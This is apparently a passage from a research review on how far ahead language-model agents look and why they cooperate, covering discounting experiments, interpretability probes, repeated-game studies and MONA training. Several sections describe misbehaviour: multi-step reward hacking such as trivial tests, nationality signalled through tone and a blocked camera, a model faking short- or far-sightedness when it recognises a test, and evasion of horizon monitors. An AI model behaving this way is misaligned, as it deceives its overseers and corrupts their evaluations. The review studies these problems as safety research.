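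A short instruction can also change a model's measured patience. Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, told 12 models to be either future-oriented or present-oriented, then gave them choices such as 20 cents in one week or 20 cents in four. Their method could only infer discount factors between 0.62 and 0.95. The instruction shifted the discount factors of DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3-mini, the two models with built-in reasoning, across much of that range. It shifted the others far less, and GPT-4o sometimes became less patient when told to think of the future. Grok-3 and Gemma gave the same answer on every trial, while the smaller Llama model's answers were so scattered that the researchers compared it to a random number generator.

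Mazyaki and colleagues regard a large shift as a strength because an assistant should adapt to its user's time preference, but it is a weakness for a developer who relies on a system's patience to deter it from cheating. DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3-mini also favoured immediate rewards when told to imagine living through a disaster. If a purchasing agent responded the same way, an urgent message from a manager might be enough to make it disregard next year's dealings with suppliers.

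### Looking inside the model

If a model's answers are unreliable, its internal workings might be a better guide to how far ahead it looks. Rios-Sialer and colleagues looked for the parts of Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 that handle choices over time. In their main causal test, activation patching, they ran the model on two prompts that differed in details such as the deadline. They copied the output of one component from one run into the other and measured how much the answer changed. The attention component at layer 24, which combines information from different parts of the text, had the largest effect. Components in layers 21, 31 and 35 also ranked highly.

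Four methods identified the same layers, 17 to 35, but that is about the upper half of the model's 36 layers, which are numbered from 0. The region isn't specific to time either, since a classifier could also use it to detect whether an earlier step in a chain of reasoning had gone wrong.

The researchers also trained simple classifiers, known as probes, to tell short-term from long-term options using the model's internal activity. The best probe, at layer 26, was right 99.2 per cent of the time, though one at the very first layer already reached about 80 per cent. The best probe used the model's activity at the end of a single option, such as "Firefighting and troubleshooting" or "Culture-building and capability development". Its high accuracy means that the model clearly represents what an option is about, but doesn't show which option the model prefers.

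They then steered the model by adding the direction found by the probe to its internal activity as it ran. The effect was greatest around layers 19 to 22, several layers before the one where the probe worked best. At layer 22 and the highest strength in the main tests, steering multiplied the odds of a long-term completion over a short-term one by about 3.4, which would raise a 50 per cent chance of the long-term choice to 77 per cent. Steering in the opposite direction made the model's writing more short-term. Pilot runs at a slightly higher strength produced incoherent text.

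On 13 open-ended questions, the same setting moved the model's advice by 2.2 points towards the long term or 4.0 towards the short term, on a scale from −10 to +10. Another language model scored the advice, and nobody checked its scores against human ratings. Steered towards the long term, the model wrote more about resilience and redesign, but a change in the vocabulary of management advice is weak evidence that the model would give up an immediate gain. The researchers acknowledge that their steering direction may capture something that is only correlated with time preference.

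The steering experiments used one small model, and the results may not carry over to larger ones. When the researchers repeated the patching on nine Qwen3 models, the important attention components were at a similar relative depth in each. But copying a single component restored around 90 per cent of the original effect in the smallest models and only 18 to 30 per cent in those with 4 billion parameters or more, so the computation seems to be spread over more components in larger models.

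### From hypothetical money to a long task

Answers about money are a poor guide to what an agent will do halfway through a long job, partly because they depend on financial knowledge as well as patience. Choosing $100,000 in ten years over $20,000 in six months earns a return of about 18 per cent a year. Someone who can't earn that much elsewhere should wait for the larger sum, even if they are impatient, and borrow against it if they need cash sooner. A model's recommendation to wait may therefore reflect financial knowledge rather than patience.

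The model also never receives the money. In a real task, defecting might let it pass a check or finish early, and the harm might come 200 actions later, perhaps after 20 minutes. A daily discount rate doesn't indicate how much weight the model gives to something 200 actions away. Rios-Sialer and colleagues used only single exchanges in their experiments, and they name longer tasks as the setting where time preference matters most.

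A more informative test would build the delayed punishment into the work. A purchasing agent could run a simulated factory for several hundred steps, with suppliers that vary in how soon they discover a false dispute and how severely they respond. The tester could ask a separate copy of the agent to predict each supplier's response, to check that it expects the punishment. Some suppliers should be unable to discover the cheating. If the agent pays them too, its honesty doesn't depend on retaliation, and the tester learns little about how far ahead it looks.

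Even a clean result would describe only the agent's behaviour, which can look far-sighted at γ = 0, as it did in Krueger and colleagues' experiments. While circumstances stay the same, a developer who wants suppliers paid may not care why the agent pays them. But if the delay before punishment changed, an agent that had only learned a habit of paying would not adjust as a far-sighted agent would.

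### When the model recognises the test

A capable model may work out that it is being tested for how far ahead it looks. In the earlier example, a button adds 1 point now and takes away 10 at the next step, so a myopic agent should press it every time. An agent with γ = 0.99 would normally leave it alone. But if that agent believes that developers will deploy only agents that seem short-sighted, and that deployment will bring it 1,000 points in 100 steps' time, it will press the button, because those points are worth 366 to it today. The test would then wrongly classify a far-sighted agent as myopic.

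A short-sighted model can appear far-sighted to the tester if approval comes quickly. The late version of o3 that Højmark and colleagues studied kept or broke a promise largely according to what it believed its grader wanted. If a model like that believed its grader valued patience, it could turn down every immediate gain in the test while caring only about the grade.

Rios-Sialer and colleagues hope developers will eventually monitor a model's internal representation of time while the model works, and step in if that representation drifts. Such a monitor would have to detect the time horizon the model uses for its own decision, whereas their probe detects the subject of a piece of text. The monitor would also need testing on models that have a reason to hide their horizon.

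Højmark and colleagues' method of changing beliefs through training suggests another approach. A developer could train copies of a model on invented documents that differ only in how long suppliers take to discover a false dispute, then give every copy the same ordinary purchasing work. If the copy that expects discovery after a year cheats more than the one that expects it after a week, the delay affects the model's decisions even though no prompt has mentioned patience. Finding the switching point would require training a separate copy for each delay.

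## Testing whether language models cooperate because of the future

Training a separate copy of a model for each delay is expensive, so most researchers have instead given a language model the rules of a repeated game and varied the discount factor, which sets how much later rounds are worth, while keeping the partner, payoffs and wording the same. If the model cooperates to avoid retaliation, it should cooperate when the discount factor is above the critical value and defect when it is below. A model that cooperates out of habit should keep cooperating in both cases.

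### Shortening the future

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, ran prisoner's dilemma tournaments in which every match had a 10, 25 or 75 per cent chance of ending after each round. Each player earned 3 points for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, while a lone defector got 5 and its partner got 0. The critical discount factor against grim trigger is therefore (5−3)/(5−1) = 0.5, so defection was the better choice against that strategy only in matches with a 75 per cent chance of ending, where the chance of another round was 0.25.

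The three tournaments compared here each began with two copies of Google's gemini-2.5-flash, two of OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini and two of each of ten simple programs, such as tit-for-tat. Every player faced every other, and over five phases the higher-scoring players grew in number while the rest declined. Before each move, the models received the payoffs, the chance of the match ending and the moves so far, and wrote a short justification for their choice.

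| Chance of ending | δ | Confidence needed | Gemini cooperates | GPT-4o mini cooperates | Gemini mentions the horizon | GPT-4o mini mentions it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 6% | 85% | 88% | 65% | 58% |
| 25% | 0.75 | 20% | 77% | 87% | 55% | 43% |
| 75% | 0.25 | never pays | 2% | 96% | 99% | 30% |

The figures in the last two columns are rough. Two other language models labelled a tenth of the justifications, and the figures include only the labels both models agreed on. The first two rows pool several tournaments, some with older models, and the 30 per cent is 3 justifications out of 10. Payne and Alloui-Cros give higher overall rates elsewhere, about 95 per cent for Gemini and 76 per cent for OpenAI's models, so the difference between the two companies' models is more reliable than the exact rates.

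Gemini cooperated more when matches were likely to last longer, as the theory predicts. GPT-4o mini's cooperation instead rose from 87 to 96 per cent as matches got shorter, but this may be a result of how the matches were built. Opening moves make up three-quarters of all moves when a match has a 75 per cent chance of ending after each round, but only about a tenth when the chance is 10 per cent. GPT-4o mini nearly always opened the shortest matches with cooperation. In the longest matches, it cooperated only 16 per cent of the time after a round in which its partner had exploited it. If it also opened those matches with cooperation, then it ignored match length and cooperated more in short matches because it had fewer occasions to retaliate. Comparing only the opening moves across match lengths would settle this.

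Its justifications fit that reading. In one, it wrote that the game had a 75 per cent chance of ending and then that cooperating could build trust for later rounds. It died out early in that tournament, after only 194 decisions, and each tournament ran only once.

Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, stated the discount factor γ and tested eight models. Nine copies of a model played a game in which one agent, the donor, could give up 1 point so that another received 5. No two agents met twice, so a recipient could not repay or punish its donor, but it could post a message about the donor that everyone could read. Agents alternated between the two roles. If the messages are truthful and later donors refuse to help anyone who has refused, refusing saves an agent 1 point now but loses it 5 on its next turn. Giving is therefore at least as good as refusing when 5γ ≥ 1,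 so the critical value of γ is 0.2.

| Model | γ = 0.1 | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.99, no messages | γ = 0.99, known last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 1% | 97% | 98% | 0% | 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning | 0% | 80% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 4% | 36% | 69% | 0% | 0% |
| Kimi-K2 | 52% | 65% | 73% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, not reasoning | 27% | 90% | 94% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 50% | 62% | 60% | 8% | 0% |
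| Llama 4 Maverick | 24% | 1% | 94% | 0% | 54% |
| GPT-4o mini | 100% | 100% | 99% | 36% | 96% |

The figures are rates of giving, averaged over five runs of 36 rounds. The agents could post messages in every condition except the one in the fourth column. Several of the mid-range figures have standard errors of around 20 percentage points, so the differences between Kimi-K2's first three results, for example, may be noise.

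Between γ = 0.1 and γ = 0.5, the first two models in the table switched from almost never giving to usually giving, as a model deterred by future losses would. GPT-4o mini gave almost every time at all three values, which is consistent with the tournaments, where the length of the match did not affect its play.

Neither study shows that any model switches at the critical value, because neither tested values close to it. Gemini changed its behaviour somewhere between 0.25 and 0.75, which is half the possible range. A sharper test of the donation game would compare γ = 0.15 with γ = 0.25.

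### Calculation, instruction or recitation

A model that switches between cooperation and defection at the right point may be weighing the future losses from defection. It may instead be following a number in the prompt, either because the prompt tells it to discount by that number or because a low number triggers defection. Or it may be repeating its training data, since much of the large literature on the prisoner's dilemma explains that cooperation fails when players are unlikely to meet again.

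There is some evidence that DeepSeek-V3.1 actually calculated future payoffs. At γ = 0.5, it justified giving by valuing cooperation at about 2 points and a single refusal at about −0.333. A donor who always gives, and always receives in return, gets −1 + 5γ − γ² + 5γ³ − …, or (5γ−1)/(1−γ²), which is exactly 2. A donor who refuses once and then keeps giving while nobody helps it gets −γ² − γ⁴ − …, which is −1/3. The model is unlikely to have found these two figures in a textbook. But this is only one example, which Zhu and colleagues selected, and the model's written justification may not have caused its choice.

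In the labelled sample from the shortest matches, Gemini cooperated only once after mentioning the horizon, and that time it had made an arithmetical mistake. It calculated that a match with a 75 per cent chance of ending after each round would last four rounds on average, but the right answer is 1.33. Four rounds is the average for a 25 per cent chance, and at that length cooperation is worth trying. Payne and Alloui-Cros take this as a sign that the reasoning shapes the decision, because a model that had already decided to defect would have had no reason to make this mistake and then cooperate. The argument is good, but it rests on one case.

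The column without messages is stronger evidence because it covers several models and many decisions. The discount factor in the prompt was still 0.99, but nobody outside the pair would learn of a refusal, so refusing had no later consequences. All four reasoning models stopped giving entirely. This suggests they were not just reacting to the high discount factor, but they could have been applying a familiar lesson about reputation.

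Payne and Alloui-Cros argue more generally that their models were not reciting training data. No published tournament had pitted these models against each other, some opponents behaved randomly, and Gemini and GPT-4o mini played differently although both were presumably trained on the same literature. This is evidence against copying moves from old tournaments, but weaker evidence against using a memorized rule such as "defect when the game is nearly over", which a model can apply to any opponent. Two models can also learn different rules from the same literature. Gemini's mistaken justification above mentioned tit-for-tat by name and cited its record of success.

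### Changing the payoffs and the story

The payoffs in those tournaments make one such rule impossible to detect. The critical value is 0.5, so a player who weighs retaliation makes the same choices as one who defects whenever the match will probably end after this round. Unfamiliar payoffs would lead them to choose differently. A tester could tell the model that its partner plays grim trigger and vary the reward for mutual cooperation, keeping the other payoffs from the earlier examples (50 for a lone defector, 25 each for mutual defection).

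| Chance of another round | Points for mutual cooperation | Critical value | Best choice | Choice under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 40 | 0.40 | Defect | Defect |
| 25% | 48 | 0.08 | Cooperate | Defect |
| 60% | 32 | 0.72 | Defect | Cooperate |
| 60% | 40 | 0.40 | Cooperate | Cooperate |

A model that gets all four right has combined the payoffs with the chance of another round. A model that plays tit-for-tat because of the strategy's reputation would cooperate in the first round every time.

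A model might get a perfect score by remembering a formula, so the tester should also disguise the game. The purchasing agent's disputed invoice has the structure of a prisoner's dilemma but doesn't include the name, the letters C and D or a table of points. Zhu and colleagues tried something similar in a simulated market. Sellers chose between good products, which took 1 point to make, and poor ones, which took none. Supplying the poor product always earned a seller 1 point more in the current sale, but in one version buyers posted public reviews.

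DeepSeek-V3.1 with reasoning supplied good products 11 per cent of the time without reviews and 99 per cent with them, much as its giving had risen in the donation game. o4-mini supplied good products 82 per cent of the time without reviews and 83 per cent with them, though it never gave anything in the donation game when nobody would hear about it. The value of the future can't explain this difference, because cheating had no later consequences in either game when there were no messages. Something about selling goods led o4-mini to behave honestly without a deterrent, and a tester who had seen only the donation game would not have predicted it.

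### Changing the length without saying so

Games with a known last round are a useful control, because a model that cooperates only to avoid retaliation should defect in that round and, if it applies backward induction, in earlier rounds too. In Zhu and colleagues' games of known length, the reasoning models gave at most 2 per cent of the time, compared with 96 per cent for GPT-4o mini.

This differs sharply from the results of Pal and colleagues, whose models mostly cooperated through ten announced rounds. The instructions may explain the difference. Zhu and colleagues' standard prompts included a short guide to finding equilibria, which recommended backward induction for games of known length and explained how to check whether a player could gain from a single deviation in endless ones. When the guide was removed from the endless game at γ = 0.99, o4-mini and DeepSeek-V3.1 with reasoning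 stayed at 100 per cent giving, so they didn't need it to find cooperation. This doesn't show whether, without the guide, they would have reasoned backward from a known ending and defected.

Cooperation in the last round is as ambiguous here as in Pal and colleagues' games, and a model that cooperates then may also weigh the future. The tester can at least check whether the model understood the rules by asking a separate copy which move would earn the most points in that round.

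A tester can check whether a model responds to the actual chance of future rounds, or only to a statement of that chance, by leaving the statement out. The model would play many matches in one long conversation without being told how long they last. Each of the first fifty matches might have a 90 per cent chance of continuing after every round, and the chance might then drop to 20 per cent without warning. A model that weighs retaliation should begin to open with defection once it has seen enough short matches, while a model that relies on a stated probability would have nothing to respond to. The reverse version announces a 90 per cent chance and then repeatedly ends the match after one or two rounds. The four studies here all told the models about the length of the match or its chance of continuing, at least in their main repeated games. Payne and Alloui-Cros did so deliberately, to test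 how models use known information rather than how well they discover it.

### Whose horizon the model uses

None of these controls would make a prompted game measure the model's own time preference. In the market, Zhu and colleagues told each agent to be self-interested and far-sighted and to maximise its reward with the stated discount factor. A model that obeys is applying a horizon it was assigned, just as an accountant who saves nothing can still value a pension at whatever interest rate the client chooses.

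It is better to vary the chance of another round, because this changes the game rather than specifying what the model should want. But Payne and Alloui-Cros also told their models to maximise their total score over the match, which amounts to assigning them γ = 1 within it. Even if Gemini had been trained to care only about the next minute, it might still have answered these prompts the same way, because the points have no effect on it after the conversation and the far-sighted answer takes no longer to write than the short-sighted one.

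The games do show that some models can work out when retaliation makes cooperation worthwhile and can act on the answer when instructed to care about it. A developer might therefore set a horizon in the system prompt instead of in training. However, whoever writes the next prompt can assign a shorter horizon, just as a short instruction shifted some models' patience in the questions about money.

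### The same future, different behaviour

In *SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026), a one-sentence reminder greatly changed how much language models cooperated, even though it didn't change the value of the future. If that value determined cooperation, the reminder should have made little difference.

The study tested five small open models in prisoner's dilemmas of exactly 30 rounds, and the prompt stated this length. The payoffs were the same 5, 3, 1 and 0 points as in the tournaments. The models played against programs, two of them "generous" and two "extortionate". The generous programs opened with cooperation and kept cooperating as long as the model did. The extortionate ones opened with defection, then reciprocated cooperation often enough to make it worthwhile for the model while still getting the larger share of the points.

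Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model, often treated the game as a single round. If p is the chance that the opponent cooperates, cooperating earns 3p and defecting earns 5p + (1−p) = 4p + 1, which is always more. In one match, the model estimated p at 0.5 from the opponent's record, compared 1.5 points with 3, and defected. This calculation is correct for one round, but the model was wrong to treat p as fixed, because the opponent's next move depended on the model's last one. Based on the programs' published probabilities, a player who always defects averages about 1.6 points per round against one of the two generous opponents and 2.2 against the other, while a player who always cooperates earns 3 against either.

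Jung and colleagues then added a reminder that the best strategy for a single round might not give the highest total over the game. Before the reminder, Qwen3-8B's cooperation rate was 53 percentage points higher when it played generous programs than when it played extortionate ones. Afterwards the gap was 80 points, mainly because the model kept cooperating with the generous programs. The reminder did not help Llama-3.1-8B, which continued to cooperate slightly more with the extortionate programs.

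Jung and colleagues conclude that the reasoning models could reciprocate but optimised over too short a horizon. The result with generous opponents supports this for Qwen3-8B. But the gap is a poor measure of foresight. Against the extortionate programs, constant defection earns 1 point per round, while constant cooperation would earn about 1.9 or 2.5. A far-sighted model that only maximised its total, as the prompt instructed, would have cooperated with all four opponents until the last round, so its gap would have been almost zero. Qwen3-8B's cooperation with the extortionate programs collapsed with or without the reminder. Either it punished them even though this lowered its own score, or it failed to work out that cooperating would earn more points.

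The reminder also drew attention directly to the mistake, so a developer who wants to know what a purchasing agent will do unprompted should give more weight to the behaviour without the reminder.

A smaller experiment in the same study came closer to varying only the future consequences of cooperating. Models played a single round with a stranger and were told either that later opponents would see their choice or that it would stay anonymous. Cooperation was higher when later opponents would see the choice, by about 12 percentage points in the reasoning models and 4 in the others. This is the expected direction if models consider future consequences, but most of their cooperation evidently did not depend on being seen.

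### More memory, less cooperation

In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had copies of the same model play each other in four games for up to 500 rounds. They varied how many earlier rounds the models could see, from none to 80, but kept the prospect of future rounds constant. In the prompt, they told the models that there was a 99 per cent chance of another round and asked them to maximise their long-term reward.

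With no history, cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma ranged from 3 per cent for Gemma-3-12B to 82 per cent for Mistral-7B. When they could see one round of history, all seven models cooperated at least 99 per cent of the time. This fits the theory, since players who remember nothing can't retaliate. But in the public goods game, where three players decide whether to contribute to a shared pot, Gemma never contributed when it could see only one round.

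Longer histories reduced cooperation in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. GPT-OSS-20B's cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell from 92 per cent with two rounds of history to 21 per cent with 80. The incentives don't require this drop, because a player with 80 rounds of history can still play tit-for-tat or win-stay, lose-shift, which use only the last round.

Cooperation seems to have fallen because old defections stayed visible and the models kept reacting to them. In the trust game, where one player hands over money in the hope of a return, Liu and colleagues still showed the models 80 rounds of history but replaced the oldest 78 with invented records of mutual cooperation. Cooperation recovered substantially in all five models they tested, so the length of the text alone does not explain the fall.

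Liu and colleagues also counted forward-looking, backward-looking and cautious terms in the models' reasoning. With 80 rounds visible, the forward-looking share of these terms averaged 0.50 where cooperation had held up and 0.34 where it had not. A model in a cooperative match has more reason to write about a shared future, so the words may be a result of cooperation as much as a cause.

Reasoning at length doesn't guarantee attention to the future either. With 80 rounds of history, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated every time in the trust game when it answered directly, but only 7 per cent of the time when it reasoned first. This was the game in which reasoning harmed the model most, but removing the reasoning generally weakened the effect of a long history. In Zhu and colleagues' games, by contrast, the reasoning models were the ones that most reliably stopped giving when giving wasn't in their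 interest. Reasoning seems to make models more responsive to whatever they reason about, whether that is future orders or a past late delivery. A purchasing agent with a complete record of its suppliers' lapses could therefore be less cooperative than the same agent in a short test, even though the suppliers' future trade is worth the same in both cases.

### What training has shown so far

All of these experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, and nearly all changed only the prompt. The exception is a fine-tuning experiment by Liu and colleagues, who collected written reasoning from the public goods game and trained Mistral-7B to imitate the examples with the most forward-looking language. They tested it on the same game and on three it had not trained on, including the traveller's dilemma, in which two players each name a sum and the lower bidder gains at the other's expense.

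| Game, with 80 rounds on view | Cooperation before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 50% | 99.9% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 85% | 100% |
| Traveller's dilemma | 17% | 96% |
| Trust game | 35% | 100% |

The cooperative action has a different label in each game, so the model had not just memorised which label to print. The transfer was less consistent than it appears in the table. At some other history lengths in the traveller's dilemma, between 12 and 25 per cent of runs turned into a race to defect.

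It is much less clear that the model learned to weigh future costs. Liu and colleagues selected the examples for their style, not their final choice, but 98 per cent ended in cooperation. The model could have learned to write hopefully about the long term and then cooperate whatever the circumstances. The tests can't rule this out, because the model only played copies of itself, always with a 99 per cent chance of another round. Two further runs would help distinguish these explanations. In a game with a 10 per cent chance of another round, a model that weighs retaliation should go back to defecting if the critical value is above 0.1. Against a partner that always defects, it should stop cooperating after a round or two. A model that had learned unconditional cooperation would do neither, and any supplier could exploit it.

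The training was also imitation. The model received no reward for its own play, so there was no discount factor or episode to set. We therefore don't know whether the training settings that control a horizon in principle would produce one in a language model. None of the four studies rewarded a model for its results in repeated games and then tested it with unfamiliar partners in longer ones. Fine-tuning on moral rewards would not answer this question, because they penalise betrayal for its own sake and so can discourage defection at any horizon. The small networks that Weis and colleagues trained did learn to cooperate when rewarded for their results in the game, but only in the prisoner's dilemma.

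A developer could run the missing experiment by training a few copies of one model with reinforcement learning in ten-round games against partners that retaliate. The discount factor, applied once per round, would be 0.3 for some copies and 0.99 for others. The tests would then use partners with new strategies, games of 100 rounds and ordinary purchasing work. In the longer games, a copy that had learned only to defect in round ten would still do so, with 90 rounds of punishment to come, while one that had learned to weigh retaliation would wait until near the end. The most telling comparison would give the copies the same game twice, once with a discount factor in the prompt and once without. If they behave alike when the prompt supplies the number and differently when it doesn't, the difference must come from their training.

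## Other ways to make defection costly to an AI

Until somebody runs that experiment, developers can't count on reinforcement learning to give a language model a horizon long enough to keep it from defecting. They could instead penalize the agent for the harm at the moment it defects, so that even a short-sighted agent takes the harm into account. They could also train the agent to dislike betrayal, to care what happens to its partner, or to prefer a modest, safe income to a gamble on taking control.

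### Approval that looks ahead for the agent

MONA stands for "myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval". Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, proposed it to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high score through a series of steps that its developers would reject if they understood where the steps led. Where ordinary training adds later rewards to an action's score, MONA scores the action by

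r₀ + A,

where r₀ is the immediate reward and A is an overseer's estimate, made without seeing what happens next, of how much the action helps or harms later prospects. As in the myopic training described earlier, γ is 0 and the overseer does the looking ahead.

The overseer's marks in the earlier grim-trigger example can be split into immediate reward and approval. Defecting then gains the agent 10 points of reward but loses it 135 points of approval. The overseer could underestimate the damage from defecting by 90 per cent and the agent would still learn to cooperate. But if the overseer doesn't foresee that the partner will retaliate, both actions get the same approval and the agent learns to defect, even if retaliation is certain.

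Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three settings, giving it exactly the same rewards as ordinary reinforcement learning. In one, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. The tests earned reward for being correct but not for covering the whole problem. Ordinary training passed the reward for the code back to the earlier step, so the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, followed by code that passed them without solving the problem. MONA kept each reward with its own step. Its model scored lower on its own tests and higher on a separate set of good ones. (The researchers had told the model that it was a bad programmer, to leave room for improvement, and they think this affected what it explored.)

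In the second setting, the model rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan from the rewritten text alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70 per cent of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Under ordinary training, the model learned to signal nationality through its tone instead, describing the same finances favourably for a Welsh applicant and doubtfully for an English one. When the researchers swapped only the nationality in the application, the ordinary model's reward fell sharply, while the MONA model's reward hardly changed.

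Under ordinary training, a purchasing agent could similarly learn to word this month's delivery notes so that next month's false dispute looks justified. MONA does not reward the note-writing step for the money the dispute later brings in.

The third setting, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid on which an agent earns a point for pushing a box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in, so an agent that blocks the camera first can score twice. Given accurate approval, agents that planned only one step ahead pushed in one box as intended. Agents with longer horizons learned to block the camera. When the researchers added noise to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well. Even with heavy noise, agents with some intermediate horizon performed well without cheating.

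### What the overseer may not look at

Showing an overseer the results of an agent's actions could improve the overseer's foresight, but it can also bring back cheating. Farquhar and colleagues tested a version of this in the loan task by having a frozen copy of the model make the decision from each summary, then using the result as approval for the summary. The cheating returned because the agent learned to write summaries whose tone swayed the frozen copy. Farquhar and colleagues therefore recommend basing approval on whether a plan looks good to the overseer, not on its results. In the extreme case, where the overseer plays out the whole task and rewards the outcome, the method becomes ordinary reinforcement learning.

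This restriction matters a great deal for cooperation because it keeps an agent from learning about retaliation that its overseer doesn't foresee. Suppose suppliers share a blacklist that the overseer has never heard of. An agent trained on long episodes could discover the blacklist by getting onto it. An agent trained with MONA could not, because being blacklisted wouldn't change the reward for the action that caused it. But MONA can teach an agent to avoid harm that will appear five years from now, which no training run is long enough to include. MONA is therefore better suited than long episodes to retaliation that comes late but is predictable, and worse suited to retaliation that comes quickly and surprises people.

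The evidence on realistic overseers is thin so far. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, started from the original researchers' released data, in which neural networks given ordinary training cheated 91.5 per cent of the time. Those trained using MONA with perfect approval never cheated and did the task as intended 99.9 per cent of the time. Heath then replaced the perfect overseer with simple classifiers trained to tell intended behaviour from cheating. The best agent never cheated, but it behaved as intended only 11.9 per cent of the time. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work. As Heath points out, an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to cheat, so this result can't show whether a learned overseer is safe.

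MONA also doesn't prevent a betrayal that takes a single step and fools the overseer. If the overseer can't tell that an invoice is correct, the agent can dispute it and get both the money and the approval. Like other kinds of myopic training, MONA doesn't guarantee that the agent ignores the future. It also limits performance, because an agent can't learn an excellent strategy if the overseer doesn't recognize its value. Farquhar and colleagues presented MONA as preparation for much stronger systems and didn't recommend it for those of early 2025.

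### Penalising betrayal itself

A developer can add a penalty for betrayal to the reward, which applies whether or not anybody will retaliate. Suppose the purchasing agent loses 15 points whenever it defects against a partner who cooperated in the previous round. If the partner cooperates again, the agent earns 35 points by defecting and 40 by cooperating. If the partner defects, the agent earns 10 points by defecting and 12 by cooperating. Even an agent with γ = 0 therefore does better by cooperating. The penalty doesn't apply against a partner who has just defected, so the agent can still protect itself.

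Other moral rewards leave the agent less protected against partners that defect. If the reward is the sum of both players' points, mutual cooperation is worth 80, one-sided defection 62, and mutual defection 50. Cooperating is then better by 18 points if the partner cooperates and by 12 if the partner defects, so the agent would cooperate even with a partner that always defects, such as by continuing to pay a supplier that never delivers.

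Economists have a subtler version called *homo moralis*. It gives some weight, κ (kappa), to what it would earn if everyone acted as it does, and the remaining weight to what it will actually earn. With a cooperating partner, defecting is worth 50(1−κ) + 25κ and cooperating is worth 40, so the agent cooperates if κ is at least 0.4. This equals the critical discount factor for the same game. But while a patient player cooperates to avoid mutual defection in later rounds, *homo moralis* cooperates because it considers what would happen if everyone defected, so it needs no future rounds and no partner able to punish it. With a defecting partner, it cooperates only if κ is above 0.46, so a weight between 0.4 and 0.46 makes it cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors.

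Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on examples derived from this kind of utility function in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*. They worked out the best strategies in simple games such as the prisoner's dilemma and wrote out the reasoning. They then fine-tuned one copy of the model on the choices of *homo moralis* and another on those of a purely self-interested player. The original GPT-4o tended to cooperate too much and respond too little when payoffs changed. Both fine-tuned copies followed their assigned preferences more consistently.

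The training also changed how the models behaved outside these games. In dilemmas about self-driving cars, both copies preferred cars that save the most lives. The self-interested copy became less willing to buy such a car when its own family would be inside, while the moral copy's answers stayed the same. Lu and colleagues then had the models set prices as rival sellers:

| Model | Prices when the prompt hinted at collusion | Prices when it stressed competition |
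|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-4o | Close to monopoly level | Slightly above the competitive level |
| Self-interested copy | Moderately above the competitive level | At the competitive level |
| Moral copy | Above the competitive level, but the lowest of the three | Well below the competitive level |

This is encouraging, since Calvano and colleagues' pricing algorithms colluded more when they were more patient. It is also odd, because if the formula covers only the two sellers, a seller who asks "what if we both did this?" should favour high prices, which earn both of them more. The moral copy did the opposite, presumably because it had learned something broader than the formula, perhaps a general idea of fairness that includes customers. That happened to be an improvement here, but a developer who chooses a utility function for its mathematical properties can't assume that the model has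 learned that function.

Reinforcement learning on moral choices gives mixed results. *MoralReason* (2025) used GRPO to train language models to follow particular ethical theories, then tested them on new dilemmas with prompts that named no theory. Models trained in utilitarian or rule-based ethics shifted clearly towards their theory. Training in virtue ethics, which concerns good character and offers fewer definite rules, worked less well.

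The model gains nothing by answering a written dilemma badly, so none of these tests shows whether the learned value would hold against a large temptation. They also don't show whether it would survive further training. Moral rewards also depend on the grader recognising a betrayal. Betrayal is a labelled move in the prisoner's dilemma, but a factory that disputes an invoice is betraying its supplier only if the invoice is correct. A grader who can't tell whether it is correct will penalise honest complaints or miss dishonest ones.

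### Caring about the partner

An agent that cares about its partner's payoff has a reason to cooperate even if it never looks ahead, and the two motives are easy to confuse. Albarracin, Pae and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment*, built agents in which they could set each motive separately. Active inference is a theory from neuroscience in which an agent predicts the results of its actions and picks those most likely to bring about what it prefers. In this study, each agent played a repeated prisoner's dilemma and valued an action at

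(1−λ) × own expected payoff + λ × partner's expected payoff.

At λ = 0 the agent is selfish, and at λ = 1 it considers only its partner.

The payoffs were 3 points each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 5 and 0 when only one player defects. Suppose an agent plans only one round and expects its partner to cooperate with probability p. Cooperating lowers the agent's expected payoff by 1 + p points and raises its partner's by 4 − p, so the agent cooperates if λ is at least (1+p)/5. This threshold is 0.2 if the partner is certain to defect and 0.4 if the partner is certain to cooperate. An agent with λ = 0.3 would therefore get it backwards, cooperating with the defector and defecting against the cooperator. In the similar game with 40-point payoffs used elsewhere, the thresholds are 0.34 and 0.26, so the same moderate concern for the partner has the opposite effect, and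 the agent sensibly cooperates only with the cooperator.

Agents in the simulations kept cooperating when both had enough concern for each other. If one had much more concern than the other, the selfish agent systematically exploited its partner. The shift from defection to cooperation was sharp, and with the partner's concern held fixed, the point where it happened depended on the path the agents took to it.

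Giving a selfish agent a learned model of its partner did not make it cooperate. In a simultaneous game, the agent's move can't change what the partner does in the same round, so predicting the partner's move better gives the agent no reason to cooperate. Planning further ahead strongly increased cooperation with a partner that played tit-for-tat, but slightly reduced it when the agent expected little reciprocity.

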